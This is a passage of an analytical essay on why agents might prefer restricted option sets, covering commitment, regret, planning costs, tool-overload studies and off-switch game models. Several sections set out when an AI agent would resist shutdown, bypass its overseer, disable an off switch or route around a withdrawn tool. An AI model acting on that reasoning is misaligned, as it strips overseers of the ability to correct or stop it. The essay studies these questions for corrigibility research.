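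The diner orders beef from the full menu whatever the value of K, because the option with the highest expected utility also has the lowest expected regret. Someone who sees only the diner's orders therefore can't detect the regret, although it affects the choice of restaurant. When K is above 0.5, the diner even prefers the restaurant that serves only chicken to the one that serves both.

Criticism from other people can have the same effect. *Scrutiny and Conservatism* (Cheung and Wang, 2026) considers a physician who chooses a treatment using private clinical judgement and expects others to compare it with whatever would have worked best. Making an experimental treatment available raises the average benefit to patients from 6 to 6.5, but it also raises the average shortfall from the best treatment in hindsight from 2 to 3.5. The physician prefers to exclude the experimental treatment if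 K, now the intensity of scrutiny, is above 1/3. An AI agent would have a similar incentive if its developers scored each action against the best one available in hindsight, because a new tool could then lower its score while improving its work.

A restriction removes this kind of regret only if the agent stops comparing its choice with the lost option. *Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) therefore distinguishes between the options an agent can still choose and the options it uses to measure regret, which may include forgone ones. If the diner can only have beef but still compares it with chicken, the meal is worth 3 − K, the same as with the full menu. If the diner can only have chicken but still compares it with beef, the meal is worth 2.5 − 1.5K, which is less than with the full menu.

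### Bargaining and the game of Chicken

The agents so far want to lose an option because of its effect on themselves. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) shows how giving up an option can help an agent by changing what someone else does. A buyer values a house at $20,000 and wants to pay only $16,000, but the seller knows this and holds out for more. The buyer then makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. A price of $17,000 would now cost him $22,000 in total, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller must take $16,000 or lose the sale.

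The game of Chicken shows the same logic more simply. Two drivers head towards each other, and each can swerve or drive straight. Stanford's *Chicken*, a teaching page, assigns a payoff of 0 to a crash, 1 to swerving alone, 2 to both swerving and 3 to driving straight while the other swerves. The table gives driver A's payoff first.

| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| A swerves | 2, 2 | 1, 3 |
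| A drives straight | 3, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each driver does best to drive straight if the other swerves and to swerve if the other drives straight. If neither knows who will give way, in equilibrium each swerves half the time and expects a payoff of 1.5. Suppose A then throws the steering wheel out of the window, as in Collins's *Strategic moves and commitment*. B can swerve and get 1 or drive straight and get 0, so B swerves and A gets 3, twice what A expected before losing the ability to swerve.

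Removing the steering wheel helps A only if B sees it happen. If B doesn't notice and still swerves half the time, A's expected payoff stays at 1.5. A also has to lose the option to swerve, not the option to drive straight. If A could only swerve, B would drive straight and A would get 1.

The tactic becomes dangerous when both sides can use it. Let r be the probability that B throws out its own wheel at the same moment. A then expects 3(1 − r) from committing. If A keeps its wheel, it gets 1 by swerving when B has committed and expects 1.5 when B has not, for an overall expected payoff of r + 1.5(1 − r). Committing is better only if r is below 0.6. Schelling describes the same danger in bargaining by letter, where each side may sign a final offer before the other's arrives, and then there is no sale. He also notes that the seller in the house example could pay the third party to cancel the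 bet, so the buyer's commitment holds only if the third party refuses to release the buyer.

Someone who bargains through an agent can give it instructions that are hard to change and show them to the other side. A company could do this with an AI purchasing agent by setting a spending limit that the seller can verify. The agent's word alone would not be enough, because an agent without a limit would also gain by claiming to have one.

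### Which restrictions such an agent would accept

An agent with a commitment preference won't necessarily accept restrictions in general. In the worked example, the coding agent's option set is worth 3 when it has both the task and the distraction, 6 when it loses the distraction, and 2 when it loses the task. An operator who saw the agent ask to lose access to the old module would learn nothing about how it would respond to losing the tool that fixes the payment page.

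Whether the agent accepts a restriction depends on the whole set of options that remains. Suppose the agent could also hand the task to a colleague, with u = 4 and v = 0. Having all three options is still worth 3, but handing over alone is worth 4. The agent would therefore accept losing the task if it also lost the distraction. It would not accept shutdown if shutdown had u = 0 and v = 0, because the value would fall from 3 to 0.

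Temptation does make shutdown less bad for this agent. Suppose that a failed attempt to avoid shutdown has a utility of −20. By the formula for how much risk an agent would take to keep its options, an agent with only the task would make the attempt if the chance of failure were below 6/26, or about 23%. The tempted agent's threshold is 3/23, or about 13%. Its preference for commitment makes it more cautious about resisting, but it would still resist if the chance of failure were below that threshold.

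The theories also differ about what happens once the restriction takes effect. The agent that changes its mind wants the quick release gone at step 0, but at step 1 it would gain 2 by getting it back. Strotz expects people to regret their precommitments later, since otherwise they would not have needed them. Such an agent may choose a restriction and later try to escape it. In Chicken, A wants the steering wheel back as soon as it sees that B will not swerve. By contrast, Gul and Pesendorfer's agent has no reason to restore the distraction, because the task alone is still worth 6 and having both is worth 3. An agent's choice to restrict itself is therefore weak evidence that it will accept the restriction later, unless we know why it made the choice.

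### Whether language-model agents meet the conditions

There is little evidence that language models have the inconsistency Strotz describes. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, found that models discount the future three to eight times less steeply than people. This doesn't settle whether models' preferences reverse over time, because reversals depend on the shape of the discount curve as well as its steepness. The hyperbolic curve that researchers usually fit to people's choices produces reversals, but Rios-Sialer and colleagues treat whether it fits language models as an open question.

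The same study did find another kind of inconsistency. It offered a small Qwen model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years, and gave it a deadline of between one and five years. Only the smaller sum could arrive in time, yet the model chose the larger one about half the time, largely according to the order of the options. Several leading models chose the smaller sum in 95–100% of cases. The small model made an error in choosing, which is different from changing its mind as a date approaches. A smaller set of options can also be better because it reduces errors. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) reports that language models choose less accurately as the number of candidates grows. But this is a planning difficulty, and worse performance with more options does not show that a model would choose to have fewer.

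In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) had twelve models choose between investments that differed in expected return and risk. The models ranked the investments consistently and rejected any with both lower returns and higher risk than another. However, adding one of these inferior investments to a menu could change how strongly a model preferred one of the other two. This shows that an option a model doesn't choose can affect how it evaluates the others, but it isn't evidence of regret, because in Sarver's theory regret doesn't change choices from a menu, and an option that could never have been best adds no regret.

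The conditions for bargaining are easier to meet because they depend more on the situation than on the agent's psychology. The agent needs a goal, a rival who responds to what the agent can do, and a limit that the rival can see. Buchanan and Foster note that language models already negotiate on behalf of people, so many of them have such rivals. Binding contracts between AI agents would give them another way to commit to limits. A purchasing agent that wants a low price could well prefer a visible spending limit, at least until a seller refuses to lower the price below that limit.

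### How a test would reveal a commitment preference

A commitment preference is a ranking of option sets, so a test has to let the agent choose between sets before it chooses an action. In the coding example, an experimenter could offer the agent access to the whole repository or to the payment code alone. Choosing the smaller set should carry a small penalty, such as a point off the final score or a few steps off the time limit, because an indifferent agent might choose it if there were no penalty. An agent that accepts the penalty strictly prefers the smaller set, provided that it understands the penalty and cares about it.

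The experimenter would then assign the agent to each set in turn and observe what it does. An agent that pays to exclude the old module, and rewrites the module when given access, has correctly predicted that it would give in. If the agent pays but leaves the module alone even when it has access, the larger set is worse for it because the option is available. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that this pattern, the same choice from both sets and a strict preference for the smaller, is equivalent to self-control in their model. Regret can produce the same pattern, as in the diner example.

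Later choices can also help measure the preference. Cheung and Wang show that an agent's ranking of menus alone gives only a lower bound on how much scrutiny it anticipates. Its choices from each menu reveal how much private information it has, and combining these choices with the ranking identifies the intensity of scrutiny exactly.

An agent can also have more ordinary reasons to choose a smaller set. In a laboratory experiment, Salgado (2006), *Choosing to Have Less Choice*, had people choose between option sets. They valued smaller sets because these indicated which options were worth having and saved effort. These effects persisted as participants gained experience. A test on AI agents would have to vary one feature at a time to tell the explanations apart.

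| Possible reason for paying for the smaller set | Change that should weaken the preference |
|---|---|
| The agent foresees a change of mind | Offer the sets immediately before it acts |
| Resisting the option is costly | Replace the option with a less tempting one |
| The agent anticipates regret or blame | Never reveal how the other option would have turned out |
| The agent is bargaining | Hide the restriction from the rival |
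| The smaller set conveys information | Remove options at random, and tell the agent so |
| A larger set takes more effort | Keep the number of options the same in both sets |

Experiments with language models need further controls. The order of the sets should vary, since both the Qwen model and those in Buchanan and Foster's study responded to an option's position. A model may also choose the smaller set because it has learned that limited access is the cautious answer. To check for this, some trials should offer a smaller set that lacks a tool the task requires. A model that gives something up to lose that tool as well prefers restriction more broadly than temptation would explain.

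*Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) has models choose between hotel rooms that differ in view, floor and price, and infers from many choices how much each feature is worth to them. An experimenter could measure how much a model values a restriction by replacing the rooms with option sets. Suppose a model chose the smaller set 73% of the time when neither choice required giving up points, which corresponds to log-odds of about 1, and each point it had to give up for the smaller set lowered the log-odds by 0.2. The restriction would then be worth about five points to the model. For open-weight models, an experimenter could skip the repeated sampling and calculate the log-odds from the model's internal scores, as Buchanan and Foster do for investments.

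A brief search turned up no test in which AI agents gave something up to choose between sets of options and then acted using each set. Buchanan and Foster's study comes closest, but its models only chose options from sets they were given. There is not yet any direct evidence that a language-model agent has a commitment preference, or that such a preference would make an agent more likely to accept a restriction someone else imposes.

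## How the cost of planning changes the value of options

The proof that more options cannot hurt may not apply to an agent that needs time and computation to consider its options and can make errors in doing so. If these drawbacks grow faster than the benefit of extra choice, the agent does better with fewer options.

Suppose an agent has n options, with values drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1, and pays c to consider each one. The best of n such options is worth n/(n + 1) on average, so the net value of the set is

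n/(n + 1) − cn

The second option raises the expected value of the best one by 1/6, but the tenth raises it by only 1/110. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best number of options:

1/(n + 1)² = c, so n = 1/√c − 1

This is 9 options when c is 0.01 and 99 when c is 0.0001. The table gives the net value of each set to each agent.

| Cost per option | 9 options | 99 options |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.81 | 0 |
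| 0.0001 | 0.90 | 0.98 |

An operator who cuts the set from 99 options to 9 raises the first agent's net value by 0.81 and lowers the second's by 0.08. Agents with different planning costs therefore prefer different limits. A lower planning cost also weakens this reason to accept a limit. If the first agent's cost per option fell a hundredfold, the cut would slightly lower its net value instead of raising it.

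All of this depends on the agent having to evaluate every option in the set. If it can evaluate only 9 of the 99, it gets a net value of 0.81 from either set and gains nothing from losing the other 90. It can do better still by evaluating options one at a time and stopping at the first one worth at least 1 − √(2c), or about 0.86. It then evaluates about seven options on average, and its net value is also about 0.86. Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a similar agent, which draws options at random until it finds one that is good enough. They point out that its performance doesn't depend on the number of options, provided the mix of good and bad ones stays the same.

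### Paying to think and paying for the menu

Economists have modelled planning costs in two ways, which disagree about whether an agent would ever want a smaller set. In the first, by Ergin and Sarver (2010), in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*, the agent decides how much to think. The value of an option set A is

V(A) = max over G of { E[max over p in A of E(U(p) | G)] − c(G) }

Here G is a way of thinking about the choice, c(G) is its cost, and E(U(p) | G) is the expected utility of option p given what the agent learns by thinking that way. The agent picks the G that leaves it best off.

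The coding agent can deploy its fix or hand it to a colleague. When testing didn't reduce its payoff, having both options was worth 8.2, and handing over alone was worth 4. If running the tests instead lowers the payoff by k, an agent with the deploy tool can test first and get 8.2 − k, or skip the tests and hand over for 4. Without the tool, it hands over without testing and gets 4. The deploy tool is therefore worth 4.2 − k, or nothing if k is above 4.2. Because planning lowers the payoff, the agent loses less when the tool is taken away and has less reason to resist.

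In Ergin and Sarver's model, an agent never gains from losing options, even when planning takes effort. They assume that adding options never makes a set worse, because the agent can ignore the new ones and think exactly as it did before. They consider the idea that someone might want a short menu to avoid overanalysing the decision, and reply that a person who chooses how much to think doesn't need one. Something else, such as regret or temptation, would have to explain a preference for a short menu.

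Their agent does care about when it learns which options it will have. In their example, a coin toss decides whether a person eats at a seafood restaurant or a steak restaurant, and the person would rather see the result before working out what to order. The coding agent has the same reason to want early notice of a restriction. Suppose that testing lowers its payoff by 2 and there is an even chance that the operator will withdraw the deploy tool. If the agent finds out first, it tests only when it can deploy, and expects 0.5 × 6.2 + 0.5 × 4 = 5.1. If it has to decide about testing before it knows, the best it can expect is 0.5 × 8.2 + 0.5 × 4 − 2 = 4.1. The agent therefore loses less from the same restriction if the operator announces it before work begins.

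Ortoleva (2008), in *The Price of Flexibility*, instead attaches the cost to the set itself:

W(A) = Σ μ(s) × [max over y in A of u(y; s)] − C(A)

The sum runs over the tastes s that the person might turn out to have, with weights μ(s), and u(y; s) is the utility of option y under taste s. C(A) is the cost of thinking that the person expects when choosing from A. It is never negative, and it is zero when A contains one option, since there is nothing to decide. Ortoleva's example is a customer choosing between three phone companies, which offer 3, 6 and 40 calling plans. The customer may prefer 6 plans to 3 because one of the 6 is more likely to fit, and also prefer 6 to 40 because 40 are too many to work through.

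A larger set can be easier to choose from. Ortoleva notes that adding the option of ten million dollars to a wine list would make the decision easier. In a more detailed version of the model, C has two parts: the effort of searching the set, which grows with the number of options, and the effort of working out one's own preferences, which depends on how finely one must distinguish between the options.

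Salgado's experiment on choosing between option sets supports the second model, at least for people. As Ortoleva describes it, participants could choose from 50 lotteries or have a computer replace them with five picked at random, which they would not see before agreeing. Nearly half (48%) took the five, compared with 32% when the original set had 25 lotteries. Participants behaved much the same whether or not they expected to learn afterwards which lottery had been best, which counts against regret as the explanation. Anyone who wanted five random lotteries could have picked five from the original list and ignored the rest. Many gave up the list instead, which suggests that ignoring options took them effort.

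### What extra tools cost a language model

In a footnote, Ergin and Sarver treat reading the menu as effortless and count only the effort of working out how much one likes the items on it. This assumption fails for many language-model agents, because their harness puts a description of every tool into the prompt, and the model has to process those descriptions at each step even if it never uses the tools.

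In *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) measured these costs at Alibaba Cloud. Descriptions of 120 tools for managing cloud networks took up more than 166,000 tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes. With 120 tools, the model Qwen3-MAX took over 100 seconds to choose one and write the call, and with 180 it took over 200. As the number of tools grew, models chose the right one less often, and the share of cases in which they called no tool rose from 8% to 19%. Li and colleagues estimated that one task with 60 tools would cost about $1.00 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $0.06 with Gemini 3 Flash.

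A shorter list can also help an agent choose the right tool, if that tool is still on the list. Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, trained a small program to decide how many tools to show for each query. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the right tool 93.1% of the time from these lists, compared with 87.1% when it always saw five tools. When the search program that ranked the tools had included the right one but hadn't ranked it first, the gap was larger, at 76.8% compared with 60.9%.

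The best length for the list of tools varied by query. In a test with 3,251 tools, a fixed list of five contained the right tool for 64.7% of queries, slightly more than the 61.9% for lists of varying length. But when the search program ranked the right tool between sixth and twentieth, the fixed list always missed it, while the varying lists included it 16.7% of the time. A short list helps a model choose among the tools it sees, but it doesn't help if the tool needed for the task is missing.

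Missing tools matter most when tools depend on one another. *ComplexMCP* (Li, Yang et al., 2026) tested models on 47 tasks with over 300 tools, many of them for simulated messaging, shopping, travel and share-trading apps. Sending a message, for instance, might first require finding the recipient's ID and unblocking the contact. Gemini 3 Flash completed 55.3% of the tasks when it could see every tool, 36.9% when it could search for tools as it worked, 27.7% when it saw only the 60 tools that best matched the request, and 13.5% when it saw only the best 30. Matching tools to the wording of the request tends to miss those needed for intermediate steps.

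The same experiment suggests that long tool lists are becoming less harmful. As Li and colleagues added irrelevant tools, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 completed markedly fewer tasks, but Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4 held up well. This fits the prediction that agents with lower planning costs gain less from a limit on their options.

### Tools that models would do better without

Even a single unneeded tool can make a model perform worse. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) wrote 500 questions that models could answer from memory, in ten subjects such as weather and geography. They asked each question once without tools and once with a tool from the same subject that could not provide the answer. For example, a model might have to name the atmospheric layer that contains most weather while it had a tool for looking up current conditions. Across six models,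 the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% without tools to 63.5% with the unneeded tool.

| Model | Correct without the tool | Correct with the tool | Called the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
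| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Llama may have failed partly because it called the tool so often, but Flash-Lite rarely called it and still lost three quarters of its answers. Flash-Lite correctly identified an anemometer without the tool, but once it had the tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Paturi and colleagues suggest that models treat the tool's purpose as a limit on what they may answer.

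If so, this problem differs from the effort of comparing many options, and it has a less drastic remedy than taking the tool away. A one-sentence system instruction about the tool's scope raised Flash-Lite's score from 23.4% to 64.4% and recovered most of the lost answers across the six models, but it also made models use the tool less often when they needed it.

Other studies find that models overuse the tools they have. In *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, Zeng, You and colleagues (2026) had models try each school mathematics problem eight times without tools, and called a problem simple if the model got it right at least half the time. When the models could then choose whether to use tools, their average accuracy on the simple problems fell by 3.3 to 14.5 percentage points, depending on the group of models. Tools helped on the harder problems, sometimes by a lot. Gemini 3's accuracy fell from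 98.0% to 86.5% on its simple problems but rose from 11.9% to 62.9% on its hard ones.

Part of both changes probably comes from how Zeng and colleagues sorted the problems. A problem that a model solved partly by luck is more likely to count as simple, and the model will tend to do worse on it when tested again, with or without tools. Paturi and colleagues compared scores on all their questions without sorting them first, so this bias doesn't affect the drop they found.

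Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, examined the internal states of six open models to find out why they overuse tools. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 tool calls on 750 easy tasks that most models could do without tools. Yet the models' internal states carried information about which tasks needed a tool. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, a simple classifier that read these states before the model replied could tell which was which 89–96% of the time.

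Telling models that tools were expensive made them skip necessary calls as well as unnecessary ones. With Qwen3-4B, each skipped call reduced accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Sun and colleagues did better by using the classifier to start the model's reply with a sentence stating whether it needed a tool. This cut calls by 38% and accuracy by only 1.7%, and it left every tool available.

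### Performing better with fewer tools and choosing to have fewer

In all of these experiments, the researchers decided which tools the model had, so the results don't show that any model would choose the restriction, or accept it more readily than a restriction that made its work harder.

An agent would choose a smaller set for this reason only if it cared how much time and computation its planning takes. The delay and expense of a long tool list fall on the operator, and a model's training may give it no reason to avoid them. Zeng and colleagues found that when training rewarded only correct final answers, models called tools increasingly often, eventually 65% more. When training also rewarded efficiency, calls fell by 66.7% in a smaller model and 60.7% in a larger one, without loss of accuracy. An agent trained only for correct answers could waste a lot of computation and still have no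 reason to prefer a shorter list.

The agent would also have to foresee that it would do worse with the larger set. Zeng and colleagues found little sign of such foresight. Qwen3-8B averaged 2.2 tool calls per problem even on those it solved without tools in more than 80% of 1,024 attempts. A model that calls a tool it doesn't need seems more likely to ask for that tool than to give something up to have it removed, although none of these studies offered models that choice.

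Even an agent that met both conditions might only want the operator to hide tools from it, while keeping the right to use them. Li and colleagues built a cloud system that does this by searching thousands of tools for each request and showing the model the most relevant. The right tools are among the first fifteen about 98% of the time. This cut the number of tokens by a factor of 23.8 while the agent kept access to more than 3,000 tools. Ignoring most of its options takes such an agent almost no computation, so it would gain little from losing them. The low scores with partial tool lists in *ComplexMCP* show that this approach doesn't yet work for every kind of task.

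Ortoleva's theory suggests how to test whether an agent avoids a set of options because of its contents or because of the effort of choosing from it. An experimenter tells the agent to prepare one plan for ten tools and another for seven, and that a coin toss will determine which plan it carries out. The experimenter then offers to raise the probability of the ten-tool plan from 50% to 51%. The agent has to prepare both plans in either case, so accepting the offer shows that it values what the ten tools can do more than what the seven can do. If the same agent picks the seven tools when it can choose one set and plan only for that, the effort of planning is the likely reason.

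### What keeps an agent to a plan when replanning is nearly free

Planning costs also affect what an agent does when a restriction breaks a plan that it has already begun. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, models an agent that discovers midway that an action has failed or a tool has gone. It can repair the plan, make a new one or give up the goal. The first two are worth

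Repair: V − Δ − c_R − σD_R

Replan: V − c_P − σD_P

V is the value of the best plan still available, and Δ is how much less the repaired plan is worth. c_R and c_P are the costs of working out the repair and the new plan. D_R and D_P are the numbers of steps that the repair and the new plan change, and σ is the cost of each changed step to people and other agents who rely on the plan, such as a supervisor who has approved it. Giving up is best when neither repairing the plan nor making a new one is worth more than the agent's alternative, such as passing the problem to a person.

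Repairing a plan makes sense when a restriction affects only a few steps, but if it affects many, the agent may do better to make a new plan. The number affected depends on how the steps are connected. In a plan of 20 steps that each depend on the one before, a single broken step means rechecking an average of 10.5 steps, including the broken one. If the plan consists of four separate chains of five steps, the average is three. An operator who withdraws one tool may therefore disrupt much more of a plan than the steps that use that tool.

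Suppose the coding agent has 20 steps left when it loses its deploy tool. A repair would change 2 steps, cost 1 to work out and leave a plan that is worse by 3. A new plan would change 12 steps. If working out the new plan costs 5, the agent repairs the old one even when σ is zero, because it loses 4 instead of 5. If replanning is free, the agent keeps the old plan only when σ is at least

σ* = (Δ + c_R − c_P) / (D_P − D_R) = (3 + 1 − 0) / (12 − 2) = 0.4

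If σ is also zero, the agent replans after every disturbance, unless it can patch small damage at no cost and with no loss of quality. Then only the cost to others keeps the agent to its plan, and only if the agent's objective includes that cost.

Over a series of disturbances, the effort of revising a plan can lead an agent to keep one it would not choose afresh. The agent tolerates small mismatches between the plan and the world, and revises once they are large enough. If revising took no effort, it would have no reason to tolerate them. Each repair may also make the plan harder to maintain, until starting again takes less effort than another repair.

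Tewari's model describes what an agent should do given its objective, and he did not fit it to data. But experiments he cites support the assumption that repairing a plan changes less of it than making a new one. In one test of travel-planning agents, repairs kept 86–92% of the itinerary, while new plans kept 57–65%.

The model applies to restrictions that an agent has already accepted. Suppose the coding agent loses the deploy tool, plans to hand its fix to a colleague, and then notices that it could release the fix through the shell. If replanning takes no effort, its earlier plan to stay within the limit gives it no reason to do so. It needs some other reason, such as caring that the operator is relying on the plan.

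Tewari recommends that designers charge agents for changing their plans. In the example, a charge of 1 per changed step would be more than enough to make the agent keep the old plan, but it would also make a new restriction more costly for the agent. With free replanning and no charge, losing the deploy tool costs the agent only the tool's value. With the charge, the least costly response is the repair, which costs 4 plus 2 for the changed steps. A charge meant to hold the agent to its plans would therefore give it a reason to resist an operator who interrupts them. A designer could avoid this by waiving the charge for changes that the operator's restriction makes necessary.

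## Deferring because the person who restricts may know better

If an agent's goal is to do what a person wants, but it is unsure what that is, the person's decision to stop it is evidence that it was about to do something wrong. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) showed that such an agent can have a reason not to disable its off switch, even if nobody programmed it to value shutdown.

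### The off-switch game

The game has two players, a human and a robot, and the robot's goal is to maximise the human's utility. The robot is considering one action, which has utility U for the human. The robot moves first. It can act immediately, bypassing the human. It can switch itself off, which has utility 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The human knows U but cannot describe her preferences well enough to write them into the robot's program. The robot knows only how likely the different values of U are.

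If the robot decides alone, it must choose before learning U, so the best it can expect is max(E[U], 0). If it waits, a rational human will allow the action when U is positive and switch the robot off when U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth E[max(U, 0)], which is never less than max(E[U], 0). The same inequality explains why options were valuable to the coding agent when it could run its tests before choosing. Here the human has the information, so the robot benefits from it only by letting her choose.

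Suppose the coding agent is considering a deployment whose utility for the operator is +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Its three choices are worth

Act: 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2

Switch off: 0

Wait: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Waiting is worth 4 more than acting because the operator would stop the bad deployments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the robot strictly prefers to wait for a rational human whenever it thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot still prefers to wait when it is 99% confident that the action is good, but waiting is then worth only 0.1 more than acting.

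An agent that is certain of U gains nothing by waiting. If it knows that U is 10, acting is worth 10. Waiting is also worth 10 if the operator is sure to allow the action, but less if the operator might wrongly stop it.

### Overseers who make mistakes

Suppose the operator makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the deployment is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e

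Acting is still worth 2, so the agent waits only if e is below 0.4. Its own decision to deploy would be wrong 40% of the time, so it defers only to an operator who is wrong less often. An agent that is 90% sure of a good outcome defers only to an operator who is wrong less than 10% of the time.

The rule is this simple only because it assumes that a good deployment gains as much as a bad one loses. If the agent is 90% sure the deployment is good but a bad one has utility −50, acting is worth 4 and waiting is worth 9 − 14e, where e is the operator's error rate. The agent would then defer to an operator who is wrong up to about 36% of the time.

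People may also judge more carefully when more is at stake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues model this by giving the human a probability of 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)) of allowing the action, where U is the action's value to the human and a higher β means a less reliable human. With β at 10, the human is wrong 27% of the time when U is ±10 and about 48% of the time when U is ±1. An agent that is 60% sure of its own judgment would consult the human in the first case and decide alone in the second. Some people cannot judge the matter at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch.

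In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017) let the error rate depend on whether the action is good. If the operator blocks a fraction f of good deployments and approves a fraction g of bad ones, waiting is worth 6 − 6f − 4g. The agent has a reason to bypass an operator who catches every bad deployment if she also blocks more than two thirds of the good ones. If she never blocks a good deployment, she is worth waiting for as long as she catches some of the bad ones.

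In practice, people who oversee AI agents seem prone to approving too much. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) reports that experienced developers trust an agent's plan to predict what it will do, and assume code is correct if it passes its unit tests. Waiting for an operator who approves everything is worth 2, the same as acting alone, so the agent loses nothing by asking her as long as asking itself doesn't reduce that value.

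Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022) examines that assumption and two others, that the game lasts only one round and that the human is rational. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the framework behind the off-switch game.) Small changes to these assumptions can produce an agent that does not defer. For example, if asking reduces the agent's payoff by 1, an operator who approves everything is no longer worth asking, although one who is wrong 20% of the time still is. Competition can also reduce the value of waiting. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond's *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* examines whether agents still defer when several of them interact. Suppose a rival takes the opportunity with probability r while the coding agent waits, leaving the coding agent with 0. Even with a perfect operator, waiting is worth 6(1 − r), which is less than acting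 is worth if r is above two thirds.

### When each side knows something the other does not

An agent that has read the code or inspected the servers often knows things that its overseer doesn't. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, show that it may then be best for the agent to bypass even a perfectly rational human. In their example, the agent has a script for deleting files. The human knows which version of the operating system she has, and the agent knows whether the script is legacy or modern code. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the script has these utilities:

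| Operating system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the agent always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the average is −1, and approves on version 2.0, where it is 2. The overall average is 1. If the agent instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 1.75.

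Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything the other knows, that side can make all the decisions without any loss. An agent can therefore always defer if it can report everything it has seen, and the agent never needs to defer if the human can tell it everything she knows. Between these extremes, giving the human more information can make the agent defer less. In a version of the example with three operating systems, the agent asks about both kinds of code when the human knows only the first digit of the version number, but about only one kind when she knows the whole number. The human is still better off, because average utility rises from 1 to 4/3.

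An agent may also fail to defer when deferring would benefit both sides. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, describes a coding agent that proposes to rewrite the login code for a non-technical chief executive. The agent has found that the change would expose a bug. For her, a harmful change has a utility of −840 and a sound one has a utility of 430. She thinks the probability of harm is 30%, which gives an expected utility of 49, so she would approve the change if asked. In Tong's model the agent can only go ahead or ask. Since asking carries a penalty of 100 and would change nothing, the agent goes ahead. If she understood that the agent asks only when something is wrong, she would stop the change. An overseer who treats approval requests as routine therefore gives the agent less reason to make them.

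### Agents that are sure of the wrong thing

The agent's uncertainty also has to include the possibility that stopping is better. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) considers an agent whose program has a 10% chance of containing a sign error. A safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. If the error is present, the agent believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. It is unsure which, but both are better than the safe action or shutdown, so no instruction from the human can give it a reason to stop.

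The faulty agent causes a loss of 50 in 5% of cases, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. The human can never gain more than 2, so the expected value is negative whatever she does. If the designers hard-code the agent to obey shutdown instructions regardless of its beliefs, she can raise the expected value to 0.9, unless the agent finds a way to avoid receiving them. Carey's result is the most serious objection to relying on uncertainty, because uncertainty protects people only from errors that the agent considers possible, and people most need an off switch for errors that the designers did not foresee.

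An agent that defers because it is uncertain may stop deferring as it learns more. According to Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an agent that is unsure of its goal may do better to learn the goal by observing people than to let them shut it down. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that an agent with other sources of information might disable its off switch, learn what it can, and then decide. Suppose the coding agent gets a favourable signal about its deployment from a source that is right 95% of the time. Its confidence rises from 60% to 97%, and the highest error rate it will tolerate in the operator falls from 40% to about 3%. It will do little harm by acting alone if what it has learned is right, but if it has become confident of something false, it is in the same position as Carey's faulty agent.

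Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that deferring to a person differs from learning from her because deferring also removes the option of ignoring what she says. In his example, an AI assistant called Rob is deciding whether to book a hotel for Alice, and believes that the booking's utility for her is equally likely to be anywhere between −10 and 90. Booking without asking has an expected utility of 40, and deferring to a perfect answer from Alice has an expected utility of 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability e, because she misspeaks or deceives herself, the expected utility of deferring falls to 40.5 − 41e. Rob therefore does better to book without asking if e is above about 1.2%. If Rob could hear the answer and still decide for itself, it would lose nothing by listening, but at an error rate of 2% it would book the hotel whatever Alice said.

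Neth also questions whether agents will always value information. An agent may avoid evidence that could mislead it if it gives extra weight to the worst outcomes or is not certain it will update its beliefs correctly.

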